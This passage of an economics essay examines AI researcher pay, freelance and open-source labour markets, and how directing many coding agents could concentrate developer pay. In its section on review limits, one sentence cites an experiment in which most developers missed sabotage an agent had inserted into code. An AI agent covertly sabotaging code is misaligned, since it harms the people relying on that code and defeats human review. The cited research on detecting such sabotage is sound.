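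Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest" (Shibu (2025), *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*), but he disputed the form of the offers more than their size. He said Meta had offered some new hires $100 million in total compensation, and that a small number of leadership roles commanded a premium (*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*). Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta that June, said publicly that he had no nine-figure deal (The Straits Times (2025), *Superstar coders are raking it in. Others, not so much*). So some offers of this size probably existed, but they were not typical.

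The amounts for named individuals come from press reports, and Meta has denied the largest. The table draws on Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* for Ruoming Pang, Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) for Matt Deitke, and Gizmodo's *Andrew Tulloch, Poster Child for Out-of-Control AI Spending, Reportedly Quits Meta* for Andrew Tulloch.

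| Researcher | Reported offer | Standing of the figure | What the researcher did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang, head of Apple's AI models team | Over $200 million over several years, if he met certain milestones | Bloomberg report | Joined in July 2025 and left for OpenAI about seven months later |
| Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher | $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first | New York Times report | Joined |
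| Tulloch, co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $1.5 billion over six years | Wall Street Journal report, which Meta called "inaccurate and ridiculous" | Refused, joined months later for undisclosed pay and left in September 2026 |

Even when the total is accurate, the person may receive far less. If a $200 million package paid out evenly over four years, someone who left after seven months would get about $29 million, or nothing if the first payment came after a year. Pang's payment schedule is not public.

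Meta paused most hiring for the new unit in August 2025, according to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025). It has continued to recruit well-known researchers, including Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, whom it hired in August 2026 (MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026)).

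The best-documented large sums since then are share awards to whole workforces. OpenAI's awards averaged $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, about 34 times what big technology companies typically gave before going public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. CTech reports that OpenAI also gave some research and engineering staff one-time bonuses of several million dollars.

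### From $50,000 to $30 million

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that postdoctoral AI researchers earn about $50,000 a year, most researchers at leading labs earn around $1 million, and the most sought-after earn over $30 million, about 600 times a postdoc's pay. These estimates are rough and come from different kinds of source. The $50,000 figure comes from survey data, the $1 million from what OpenAI researchers told Levels.fyi, and the $30 million from news reports, so the doubts about Meta's offers also apply to that last figure.

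The essay explains the gaps with Rosen's superstar theory, starting with the size of the market. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, and a handful of models serve them all. A researcher whose idea makes those models worth ten cents more a year to each user creates about $100 million in value a year.

Labs can't easily replace a superstar researcher with several good ones, because scarce computing power limits how many experiments they can run. Epoch AI imagines a lab with room for ten large experiments. A superstar gets useful results from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring a second very good researcher doesn't help much, because that person would learn the same two things.

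The lab could instead buy more computing power. A very good researcher who succeeds with one experiment in five needs 15 experiments to get three useful results, five more than the superstar needs. If each experiment costs $10 million, the extra five cost $50 million, so the lab could pay the superstar up to $50 million more without spending more overall, as long as the third result is worth that much. If each costs $10,000, the superstar's advantage is worth only $50,000. A lab that can't get more chips at any price might pay the superstar even more.

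The example depends on very good researchers all choosing the same experiments. If one spotted a promising experiment that another had missed, the two together could match the superstar, and the lab would have no reason to pay the superstar more than their combined salaries. Epoch AI accepts that researchers differ in this way, and notes that a lab with many superstars might gain little from another.

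Competition between labs further increases how much a researcher is worth to them. Epoch AI suggests that automating much of human work could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year to the winning lab. If the prize were $10 trillion, a researcher who raised a lab's chance of winning by a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth $100 million to it. Much of that gain would come at the expense of rival labs, so the researcher's pay could far exceed their value to society.

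The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that labs bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the researcher. On this view, the premium goes to people who can fix whatever is currently holding the labs back, and it will shift when the bottleneck does, even if those people are as good as ever. Local television stars also earned most where stations competed for them, and several rich labs compete for AI researchers. Metz, for example, went from Thinking Machines to OpenAI to Meta in about eight months.

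Epoch AI expects superstar pay to grow as more people use AI and top researchers direct many AI agents. But better models could also reduce it. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, though on small problems. If a model could pick three good experiments out of ten by itself, a superstar would have to pick at least four to be worth higher pay.

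### Secrets, management, shares and overbidding

Researchers also know valuable secrets. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes Chinese companies paying for "recipes", which cover how large to make a model, how to mix its training data and which methods work. One full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan, so a company can save a lot of money by hiring someone who knows which experiments failed. If this is the main reason for high pay, a researcher's pay should depend heavily on where they last worked and how recently. It should also fall as people change jobs and the recipes spread. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would be hard to test because the people with the best secrets often also have the best judgement.

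The same article reports that pay is also rising fast for beginners. Doctoral interns in the most important teams at the biggest Chinese companies can now earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, whereas two years ago the average was about 10,000 yuan a month. One engineer says that ordinary researchers now expect at least 2 million yuan a year, up from 1 million the year before. Neither secrets nor superstar talent easily explains these rises, so a general shortage of AI specialists is probably part of the reason.

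Some of the highest-paid people are also managers, whose decisions, like those of chief executives, affect everything their teams produce. Pang ran a team at Apple and then oversaw AI infrastructure at Meta, which fits Bosworth's remark about leadership roles. But management is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Meta hired Deitke as a researcher, and the reported package was far larger than the median pay of chief executives in the S&P index, which was $17.1 million in 2024 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

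Much of this pay may exist only on paper, because employees of a private company can't easily sell their shares. This doesn't apply to Meta's offers, since anyone can sell Meta shares once they own them. It has applied less to Anthropic's pay since November 2026, when the company set a price of $83 a share for its stock-market listing. At that price, its outstanding employee options and share awards were worth $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million per worker, before tax and the cost of exercising the options (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*, 2026). OpenAI is still private, but Parekh expects it to list in 2027 (*AI*, 2026).

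How much employees gain from the listing also depends heavily on when they joined. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* that at least 400 early hires stood to have $100 million or more each. Suppose two equally good engineers each receive $500,000 in shares in the same company, one when it is worth $5 billion and the other when it is worth $350 billion. If the company later reaches $1.5 trillion and issues no new shares, the first has $150 million and the second about $2.1 million, a 70-fold gap due entirely to when they received their shares.

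Labs may also overestimate what stars contribute. Over one year Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to figures that 宁 cites. Pang and Tulloch both left within a year. Past success may also not carry over to a new team. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that scientific institutions should build collaborative structures instead of chasing top talent.

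Still, the bids look less reckless compared with the cost of computers. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said Meta had $10 billion to spend on talent (Fortune (2025)), while MediaPost reports that Meta plans to spend more than $600 billion in the United States over three years. If the new researchers made that investment 2% more productive, they would add $12 billion, which is more than the talent budget. Meta may have overpaid for particular people, but a few early departures don't show that the whole effort was a mistake.

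### What a recruiter earns at OpenAI

A recruiter at OpenAI earns about $580,000 a year, according to Levels.fyi, 3.7 times the roughly $155,000 that recruiters earn in the wider market. The most likely explanation is the employer premium, since OpenAI gives valuable shares to its staff generally, including those who aren't researchers. Research talent and technical secrets can't explain the gap, because recruiters don't design experiments or know how to train a model.

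The OpenAI figure comes from only seven people, who chose to report their pay. They may be unusually senior, and a recruiter who can persuade a star researcher to change labs may be worth a lot. But even a true ratio of 2 would be a large premium for working at one company. If OpenAI paid engineers the same 3.7 times the market rate, someone who could earn $200,000 elsewhere would get about $750,000 there without being any better at the job.

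High pay at Anthropic also seems to extend well beyond the stars. Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that the company spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per worker per month. Shares made up $1.1 billion of this, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*. The remaining $600 million or so, spread over 5,300 people, comes to about $450,000 a year each in salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. Anthropic can afford this because its annual revenue is about $6.6 million per employee, roughly twice Meta's.

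Akcigit and colleagues provide firmer evidence, because they followed the same researchers from one job to the next. AI researchers who left universities for industry ended up earning 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities. Their talent presumably didn't change when they moved, but they wrote far fewer papers and obtained more patents. Some of the extra pay may also compensate them for losing academic freedom.

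The employer premium therefore accounts for much of the gap between people inside the leading labs and similar people outside them. It can't explain why one researcher at a lab earns $1 million and another $30 million. The superstar theory, secrets, management and luck in when somebody joined all remain plausible explanations for that gap. Not every lab pays its most important people very different amounts. According to *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026), the company's seven founders hold almost equal stakes under a policy of internal pay parity, although it is very unlikely that they all contributed equally.

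### How ordinary software work compares

A developer at a large technology company shares two of an AI researcher's advantages: a huge market and an employer rich enough to pay almost everyone well.

Few developers, though, need $10 million of computing power to test an idea. If the first version of a feature fails, the team can usually write another, and coding agents have made rewriting cheaper. An employer can therefore make up for slightly worse judgement with more attempts, which limits how much it will pay for the best judgement.

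Rival employers also find it harder to identify the best developers than the best researchers. Researchers build reputations through papers, and companies name them in technical reports on new models, while most commercial code is private. Developers' work, such as improving a stock-keeping system, also rarely decides which company wins a market worth trillions.

The closest parallel in ordinary software may be the time it takes to review code. Suppose agents propose 100 changes a week and a team can review only ten. A developer who reliably picks the most valuable ten is in much the same position as the researcher choosing experiments, and a second developer who would pick the same changes adds little. But the employer can often hire more reviewers or delay a release. The cost of doing so would limit the premium for good judgement, and it is usually far below the cost of training an AI model.

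## Open-source authors and freelance programmers

Outsiders rarely know who deserves credit for commercial code, but open-source software and freelance platforms are partial exceptions. Anyone can look up who contributed to an open-source project and which other projects use it, and freelance platforms keep records of bids, hires and ratings. These records help test two assumptions behind Herrengt's prediction: that AI gives the best programmers a bigger lead, and that the people paying them can tell who the best are.

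### Luck, momentum and lasting advantage

An open-source package is reusable code that other programmers build into their own projects, so one author's work can reach a huge number of users, as Rosen's superstar theory requires. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) reconstructs programmers' careers from public GitHub records from January 2015 to September 2025. It counts one person's contribution to one project as a "work", which gives 102.2 million works by 6.15 million people.

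About 908,000 of these people had contributed to projects that publish packages. Ibrahim and Zaki measured their success by counting how many other packages came to depend on each work, directly or through one intermediary. For works with several contributors, Ibrahim and Zaki divided the credit by each person's share of the code changes. Success was very unequal, as 63% of works still had no dependents after five years.

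The timing of a person's biggest success was close to random. On average, it came 54.8% of the way through their list of works, compared with the 56.2% expected if every work were equally likely to be the biggest success. (The expected figure is more than half because the first of five works counts as 20% and the last as 100%.)

The size of people's successes was less random. To separate lasting advantages from temporary ones, Ibrahim and Zaki used this equation:

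r(k) = A + B × ρᵏ

Here r(k) is the correlation between the success of works that are k places apart in the same person's career. A lasting personal advantage should link someone's first work to their tenth as strongly as to their second, so it appears as the constant A. Momentum, such as the attention that one hit brings to the next project, should fade, so it appears as B × ρᵏ, which shrinks as k grows because ρ is less than 1. If A were 0.25 and B and ρ were both 0.5, neighbouring works would have a correlation of 0.5, works two places apart 0.375, and works ten places apart just over 0.25.

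Among people with at least five works, A was about 0.25, so the lasting factor accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in success. Ibrahim and Zaki also estimated that it explained about a fifth of the persistence in success from one work to the next, and that momentum explained the rest. This second estimate is fragile, because the lasting factor's share ranged from 18% to 100% depending on which half of the sample they used and how they handled a gap in the records between 2020 and 2022. It is much more certain that a lasting factor exists, since they found one in all 54 versions of their analysis.

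The lasting factor reflects more than skill. A programmer who is famous or works on central projects might keep attracting users without writing better code. The results are therefore consistent with both Rosen's explanation of stardom and Adler's.

### The same people before and after ChatGPT

If AI multiplied the advantage of the strongest programmers, the lasting factor should have become more important. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 421 people's careers in 2015–2019 with their careers from January 2023. The factor's share of the variation in success rose from 0.29 to 0.38. But when they split the careers of an earlier group at July 2017, long before ChatGPT, the share also rose, from 0.31 to 0.37. Most of the later increase therefore looks like an effect of longer careers. The difference between the two increases, which estimates AI's contribution, is about 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval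 from −0.22 to 0.23.

This is consistent with no change, but also with quite a large one, since a rise of 0.2 from 0.29 would be an increase of about two-thirds. The comparison also can't test the effect of coding agents, because it covers only work begun by about September 2023, so that each work had two years to gather dependents before the data ended. It leaves out newcomers too, who might gain the most from AI. Ibrahim and Zaki provide fairly good evidence that early AI tools didn't transform the ranking of established package authors, but little evidence about what has happened since.

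Dependents and downloads don't measure pay. Most open-source packages are free to use, so an author whose package has ten thousand dependents may earn nothing from it directly. Often the author makes money only if the work leads to a job or a contract, and for that an employer has to notice the work and judge it correctly.

### When every application looks good

Employers have traditionally learned something about candidates from good job applications because writing one takes effort. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* explains that such signals are credible only if some candidates need more knowledge and effort to produce them than others. AI removes much of the advantage that programmers who understand a job have in writing a specific proposal for it. Without AI, those who don't understand the job must work harder or send something generic.

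*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied the effect on Freelancer.com, where programmers compete for jobs by submitting a price and a short proposal. It examined about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and used an AI model to score proposals from 0 to 18. The score mostly reflected how closely the proposal addressed the particular job.

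Before ChatGPT, raising this score by one standard deviation improved a programmer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26. Employers had good reason to care about the score, because programmers who spent longer on a proposal tended to write a more specific one and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. On average, programmers spent less than 90 seconds on each application.

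In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that wrote proposals automatically. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and those that programmers spent more time on scored lower. By 2024 a better score was worth only about $15 to an applicant, and it no longer predicted whether the programmer would do the job well. Time spent on the application still did, but employers couldn't see that, so they had lost an easy way to identify better programmers.

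To estimate how much this could affect hiring, Galdin and Silbert modelled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of programmers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. The more able programmers tended to have higher costs, so they lost work when employers had little to compare except price. Visible characteristics such as country and reputation explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

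These results come from simulating a more extreme change than the one that occurred, since real employers still gave proposals some weight. In the actual data, the average winning bid fell from $113 to $108, but the jobs and applicants had also changed. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of Freelancer.com, found that employers gave less weight to cover letters but found no evidence of an effect on overall hiring or wages. Both studies could be right, because the number of hires and the average wage can stay nearly the same while different people get the work.

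### Less weight on credentials, more on price

The clearest sign that strong freelancers can lose from AI comes from writers. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses Upwork records to compare writers and editors with freelancers in less affected occupations. In the months after ChatGPT's release, the writers and editors got 2% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less per month. Those with strong records were not protected, and the top freelancers may have lost the most.

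INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* quotes Hui as saying that every 1% of extra past earnings meant a further 1.7% fall in monthly income. That rate can't hold for large differences, because someone who had earned 60% more would lose their whole income. The direction of the result is therefore more useful than its size. In an earlier version of the study, Hui, Reshef and Zhou suggested that AI might narrow gaps among workers.

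Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for the same pattern across all kinds of work on Upwork. They followed 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. For each quarter, they estimated how well a freelancer's profile (including education, work history and ratings) and hourly rate each predicted the number of contracts the freelancer won. After ChatGPT's release, the profile's contribution to the prediction fell by about 7.8% in the work most exposed to AI, compared with unexposed work, while the hourly rate's contribution rose by 1.1%.

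Part of this may reflect lower demand for some occupations rather than a change in what clients value. A profile also shows a person's occupation, so if clients order fewer translations, the word "translator" will predict less work even if they care about credentials as much as before. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the total fall follows mechanically from lower demand in exposed occupations.

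Siddiq and Zhang's comparison of strong and weak profiles is more convincing. Freelancers with stronger profiles had always won more contracts, but by the final year their workload relative to everyone else's had fallen about 10% further in the most exposed work than in unexposed work. Clients had also moved towards cheaper freelancers. When Siddiq and Zhang randomly shuffled the exposure scores among types of work, each effect appeared at this size fairly often on its own, but both appeared together in only 0.5% of the shuffles.

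How far this applies to programmers is uncertain. The exposure scores measure the share of tasks on which an AI model could cut the time by at least half, and they range from 0 to 0.80, the score for translation. Web development scores 0.31 and most other software development 0.05. If the effect is proportional to exposure, as the analysis assumes, the 10% shift becomes about 4% for web developers and less than 1% for most others. But the scores predate coding agents and look much too low for software today.

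Other evidence on freelance programmers is mixed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites one study in which demand for software and web development fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive work after ChatGPT's release. It cites another in which web developers completed more tasks and earned more on average. Perhaps clients stopped posting the simplest jobs and the remaining ones paid better.

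According to Upwork figures reported in Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025), freelancers on AI-related work earn over 40% more per hour than others, and most of the extra money went to people who already had experience in their field. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), by OpenAI and Upwork, found that fixed-price budgets were about 52% larger for AI-related jobs than for other jobs of the same type. Those jobs also involved slightly more tasks, so the larger budgets don't necessarily mean higher hourly pay. AI could therefore narrow pay gaps among people doing ordinary freelance work while widening the gap between them and AI specialists.

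Clients can also gain from the time that AI saves by paying less for each job. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. Their accounts suggest that when clients use the same tools, prices become based on the faster working time. Suppose a job used to take ten hours at $20 an hour and now takes four. A client who knows this may offer $80 instead of $200, and the freelancer then needs more jobs to earn the same income.

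### Pay when employers can't recognise skill

Herrengt expects employers to pay much more for people whose judgement they trust. But they can do so only if they know who those people are. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, and competition makes employers pay each applicant what they expect that person's work to be worth. AI makes the strong developers more valuable but also makes applications less reliable:

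| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a strong developer's work | $140,000 | $200,000 |
| Value of a weak developer's work | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Applications that give the right impression | 90% | 60% |
| Pay of applicants who look strong | $132,000 | $144,000 |
| Pay of applicants who look weak | $68,000 | $116,000 |
| Ratio of true values | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Ratio of pay | 1.9 | 1.2 |

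Before AI, nine in ten applicants who look strong are strong, so employers offer 0.9 × $140,000 + 0.1 × $60,000 = $132,000. Afterwards, only six in ten are, and the offer rises only to $144,000, although the value of a strong developer's work has risen from $140,000 to $200,000. The pay gap narrows even though the true difference between developers grows. A fairly stable pay ratio is therefore weak evidence that AI has left differences in skill unchanged.

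The example fits freelance platforms better than ordinary employment. Over 99.9% of the applications that Galdin and Silbert studied came from people who had never worked for the client before. A company can watch its staff for years and raise their pay as it learns who is good. At the software firms that Andersson and colleagues studied, pay gaps grew a lot after people joined, though share options explain some of that growth. Hidden skill should therefore narrow gaps in starting pay more than gaps in the pay of experienced staff.

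### Reputation, trials and public records

Employers on Freelancer.com seem to have responded by relying more on reputation. Among the applications they probably read, a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth about as much as a $28 price cut before ChatGPT and a $46 cut by 2024. Reputation still predicted good work, so relying on it more probably helped somewhat, but it's a poor guide to ability, and newcomers don't have a reputation yet. Some of the change may also reflect the number of applications per job, which rose from 29 to 63 and gave employers more reason to look for a shortcut. On Upwork, by contrast, Siddiq and Zhang found that reputation had become less important in work exposed to AI.

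Galdin and Silbert suggest two other remedies: screening that applicants can't pass by using AI, and short trial contracts that let employers see people at work. They tested neither, and they couldn't read the private messages in which employers may question applicants. Their simulation also suggests that employers may be slow to change, because employers as a group lost almost nothing when proposals became uninformative, as lower wages made up for weaker hires.

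A trial can still be a bargain for one company. At a salary of $130,000, a two-week trial costs about $5,000. If half the applicants are strong and the trial always identifies them, the company will need two trials on average, or $10,000, to find someone whose work is worth $200,000 a year. Rival employers who haven't seen the trial would offer at most $144,000, so the company could pay $150,000 and keep most of the benefit. Trials would raise a strong developer's pay much further only if other employers learned the result and bid, as competing television stations did for local stars.

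Open-source work has the advantage of being visible to every employer. AI makes it easier to produce a respectable-looking project, but other programmers still have to decide whether to depend on it. Ibrahim and Zaki advise people who read GitHub profiles to look for consistent success across many works instead of one big hit. They randomly split each person's career into halves and compared average success in each. The correlation between the halves was 0.29 for people with at least three works and 0.53 for those with at least ten. Even ten works give only a rough idea of someone's lasting advantage, and few graduates have that many.

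Beginners may also find it harder to build a record that shows how skilled they are. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) points out that early work normally builds skill as well as demonstrating it, whereas people using AI can produce work that looks skilled without learning much. In the paper's theoretical model, AI leads the strongest workers to put in more effort. A talented graduate might therefore have to do considerably more than earlier graduates did to get the same recognition.

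## What a winner-take-most market for developers would look like

In a winner-take-most market, a small share of workers receives most of the pay. Suppose several companies together spend $15 million a year on 100 developers. Coding agents then let the best five do much of the others' work, and the companies pay those five most of the same $15 million.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best-paid developers | 5 on $300,000 | 5 on $1.4 million |
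| Other developers | 95 on about $142,000 | 35 on $160,000 and 30 on $80,000 |
| Without work | 0 | 30 |
| Top five's share of pay | 10% | 47% |

Sixty people are now much worse off, but the usual pay statistics look healthy. Average pay among employed developers rises from $150,000 to about $214,000, and median pay from $142,000 to $160,000. The 90/50 ratio stays at 1.0. The top five are only 7% of the 70 people who still have jobs, so the person at the 90th percentile earns $160,000, the same as the median.

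Other measures do pick up the change:

| Measure, among employed developers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 90/50 ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90/10 ratio | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 99/50 ratio | 2.1 | 8.75 |
| Top 1% share | 2% | 6.5% |

The 90/10 ratio doubles only because 30 people took a pay cut. It would be 2.0 even if the top five still earned $300,000, so it can't detect stars. The 99/50 ratio and the top 1% share of pay can detect them, but the official American wage survey publishes no percentile above the 90th and leaves out company stock. If the top five each received $300,000 in salary and $1.1 million in stock, their share of the pay recorded by the survey would rise only from 10% to 16%.

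We would also need to know what happened to the 30 people without work. If we count them as earning nothing, the 90/50 ratio doubles to 2.0. A survey of employers wouldn't include them, and some will have moved to other occupations, so researchers would have to follow the same people from year to year.

It also matters where the top five work. If five companies each employ one of them alongside ordinary developers, the large pay gaps are within companies, as we would expect if agents multiplied the advantage of the best people. If all five work for one rich company that pays everyone well, the gap is between employers and may have little to do with skill. Following people who change jobs would also help tell these explanations apart, because developers should keep most of their high pay after a move if it reflects their skill rather than their employer.

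### How many agents one person can direct

Software already meets Rosen's condition that one person's work can reach a huge market cheaply. A large increase in what one developer can produce by directing many agents is the main thing that could now push the field towards a winner-take-most market.

Most people don't yet direct many agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined how people used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in the week before 11 June 2026. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents running at once, compared with 11% of OpenAI's own staff. Among staff, 29% had five or more running at once at some point. The median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours a day, while those of an employee at the 99th percentile ran for about 71 hours a day.

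That is a 28-fold difference in running time. But an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful, and OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of the tool. Running time also grew faster in percentage terms among lighter users, although the heaviest users added more hours.

Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found a similar pattern in 30 days of records from Claude Code. About 84% of users never ran more than two agents at once, and 4.7% ran four or more. Even people who sometimes ran several spent over 80% of their active time running only one. The heaviest users made a median of 69.5 commits during the month, while the median single-agent user made none. But the heaviest users were also active for 32.5 hours, compared with less than one hour for single-agent users.

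Better tools can somewhat raise the number of agents a developer runs at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 16 developers two sets of six small programming jobs, with 20 minutes for each set. For one set, the developers had a dashboard that helped them plan the work and see which agents needed attention. With it, they ran 3.25 agents at peak instead of 2.31, and finished 63% more jobs per minute. But they did not feel significantly more in control of the agents, and the experiment didn't require them to review or merge the code.

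Review may be the harder limit. Long and colleagues cite estimates that an agent writes 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a person who is concentrating reads 20 to 40. At those rates, even the fastest reader could keep up with less than a third of one agent's continuous output. They also cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice sabotage that an agent had inserted. The engineer Osmani writes in *Your parallel Agent limit* that people can supervise more agents than they can deeply understand. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally "fried" from trying to keep up.

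The limit on how many agents one developer can supervise is rising, though. Duthu (2026), in *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, describes going from a self-imposed maximum of two agents in March to as many as a dozen in June, with review replacing coding as the bottleneck. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers at work and then studied online discussions among others. They found that developers coped by planning more carefully, writing reusable instructions and giving some of the supervision to other agents. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents will replace human reviewers altogether, since an agent can consider a whole project's tests, history and documentation at once.

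If agents did take over most review, one person could oversee far more work, but that alone would not concentrate pay among the best developers. Suppose a strong developer can check 12 changes a day and a weaker one can check six. If agents handle the routine checks and pass on only one change in ten, the two developers can get through 120 and 60. The strong developer still does only twice as much, so an employer could hire two weaker developers instead. A company that needs 120 changes a day would need one strong developer instead of ten, so the effect might be fewer jobs without much higher pay for those who remain. For pay to become concentrated, the strong developer would also have to catch mistakes that weaker ones would miss, however many of them the company hired.

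Evidence that teams are shrinking is mostly anecdotal. Osmani (2026) observes in *The Next Two Years of Software Engineering* that companies now often prefer smaller teams with better tools. Long and colleagues mention Cursor's report that one engineer with a fleet of agents took on an 18-month migration, but Cursor sells such agents and presumably chose a flattering example.

### What would keep pay spread out

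A lot of software has to suit one customer. A developer building a wholesaler's stock-keeping system has to learn how that warehouse handles returns and damaged goods, and a brilliant developer elsewhere can't serve every wholesaler without doing the same for each. Adventures in Nodeland points out that somebody still has to understand the business well enough to decide what the software should do, and to maintain it as the business changes. This protects local developers most where customers differ a lot. If agents make it cheap to adapt one standard product to each warehouse, the company that sells the product could take much of the local work.

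Pay bands, the salary ranges that many large employers set for each grade, also limit what stars earn. A developer in a band that ends at $200,000 can't earn $1.4 million without a promotion or a special arrangement. Employers have reason to keep the bands because colleagues who learn of a sevenfold gap may leave or stop helping the star. But bands usually cover salary, and companies can get around them with shares and bonuses, so the bands would probably slow a winner-take-most market more than prevent it.

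Growing demand could do more for everyone else. In the example, the companies' spending on developers stayed at $15 million. It would have to grow by about $6.1 million, or 41%, to re-employ the 30 people without work at their old pay and restore the old pay of the 30 who now earn $80,000. The top five would still receive a third of the money, so pay would be much more concentrated than before, even though nobody would earn less.

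Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated, from the prices of similar freelance jobs, that the value of a typical task rose by about 25%, with increases in almost every kind of work. This suggests people are giving agents larger jobs, but it doesn't show whether customers will pay for enough extra software to keep everyone employed.

### Who would keep the gains

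Even if agents made the best developers far more productive, those developers might not earn much more. Suppose an agent lets a developer produce work worth an extra $300,000 a year. If one AI company had the only agent good enough for the job, it could charge almost all of that. If several companies offer similar agents, competition should push the price towards the cost of running them. The leading models have often been only a few points apart on Epoch AI's index, which makes the second case more likely for now.

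The gain from an AI agent can go to its supplier, the developer, the employer or the customers. If few developers can direct the agent well, rival employers will bid up their pay. If many can, the employer keeps what the supplier doesn't take, at least until competitors with the same agents cut their prices and pass the gain on to customers. Top developers therefore keep most of the gain only if they are scarcer than both good AI models and employers who want to hire them.

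Workers' share of income in the United States has been falling. It reached 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). That was the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, and corporate profits rose 9% in the same quarter (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). On a different measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

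AI should not be blamed for most of this decline. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr, who dates the start of the decline to 2001. The labour share also can't reveal a winner-take-most market, because a star's salary counts as labour income like anyone else's. In the payroll example, developers as a group receive $15 million both before and after. The falling share is a reason to doubt that workers will automatically receive the gains from AI, but it doesn't show which developers would receive them.

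AI could also make both workers and employers worse off. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a firm that wants careful work but can observe only whether the result is good. Careful work always succeeds, but careless work sometimes does too. The firm can refuse to pay for a failure, but it can't fine the worker. AI makes both kinds of work easier, especially careless work.

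Suppose careful work always produces a result worth $400,000 to a firm, while careless work does so 80% of the time, and the firm pays only for success. A developer would need $60,000 to make up for the effort of a year of careful work, or $30,000 for careless work, and takes a job only if expected pay exceeds that amount by at least $70,000. Careful work raises the chance of being paid by 20 percentage points, so the firm must offer at least $150,000 for success to justify the extra $30,000 of effort (20% of $150,000 is $30,000). AI then reduces the amounts needed to make up for the effort to $55,000 for careful work and $10,000 for careless work. The difference is now $45,000, so the firm would have to offer at least $225,000 for success to get careful work.

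| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay needed for careful work | $150,000 | $225,000 |
| Firm's profit from careful work | $250,000 | $175,000 |
| Pay needed for careless work | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Firm's average profit from careless work | $220,000 | $240,000 |

AI changes the firm's preference from careful to careless work, so the developer's pay falls from $150,000 to $80,000. Even allowing for the easier job, the developer is $20,000 worse off, and the firm's profit falls by $10,000. These losses can grow when Fahn and colleagues extend the model to a whole labour market. Lower profits lead firms to advertise fewer jobs, which leaves workers with worse alternatives and makes bad jobs more attractive to employers.

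This model has no stars, but it describes another way well-paid ordinary jobs could disappear. Its main assumption seems plausible for code, because an agent can quickly produce something that runs, while checking it properly still takes effort. But the evidence Fahn and colleagues cite comes mostly from other kinds of work, such as writing and customer support. Software firms can also observe more than the model allows. In the example, a firm that could tell directly whether a developer had been careful would need to pay only $125,000 and would make $275,000. Good ways to check developers' work would therefore protect pay as well as quality.

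### Too many contestants or too few

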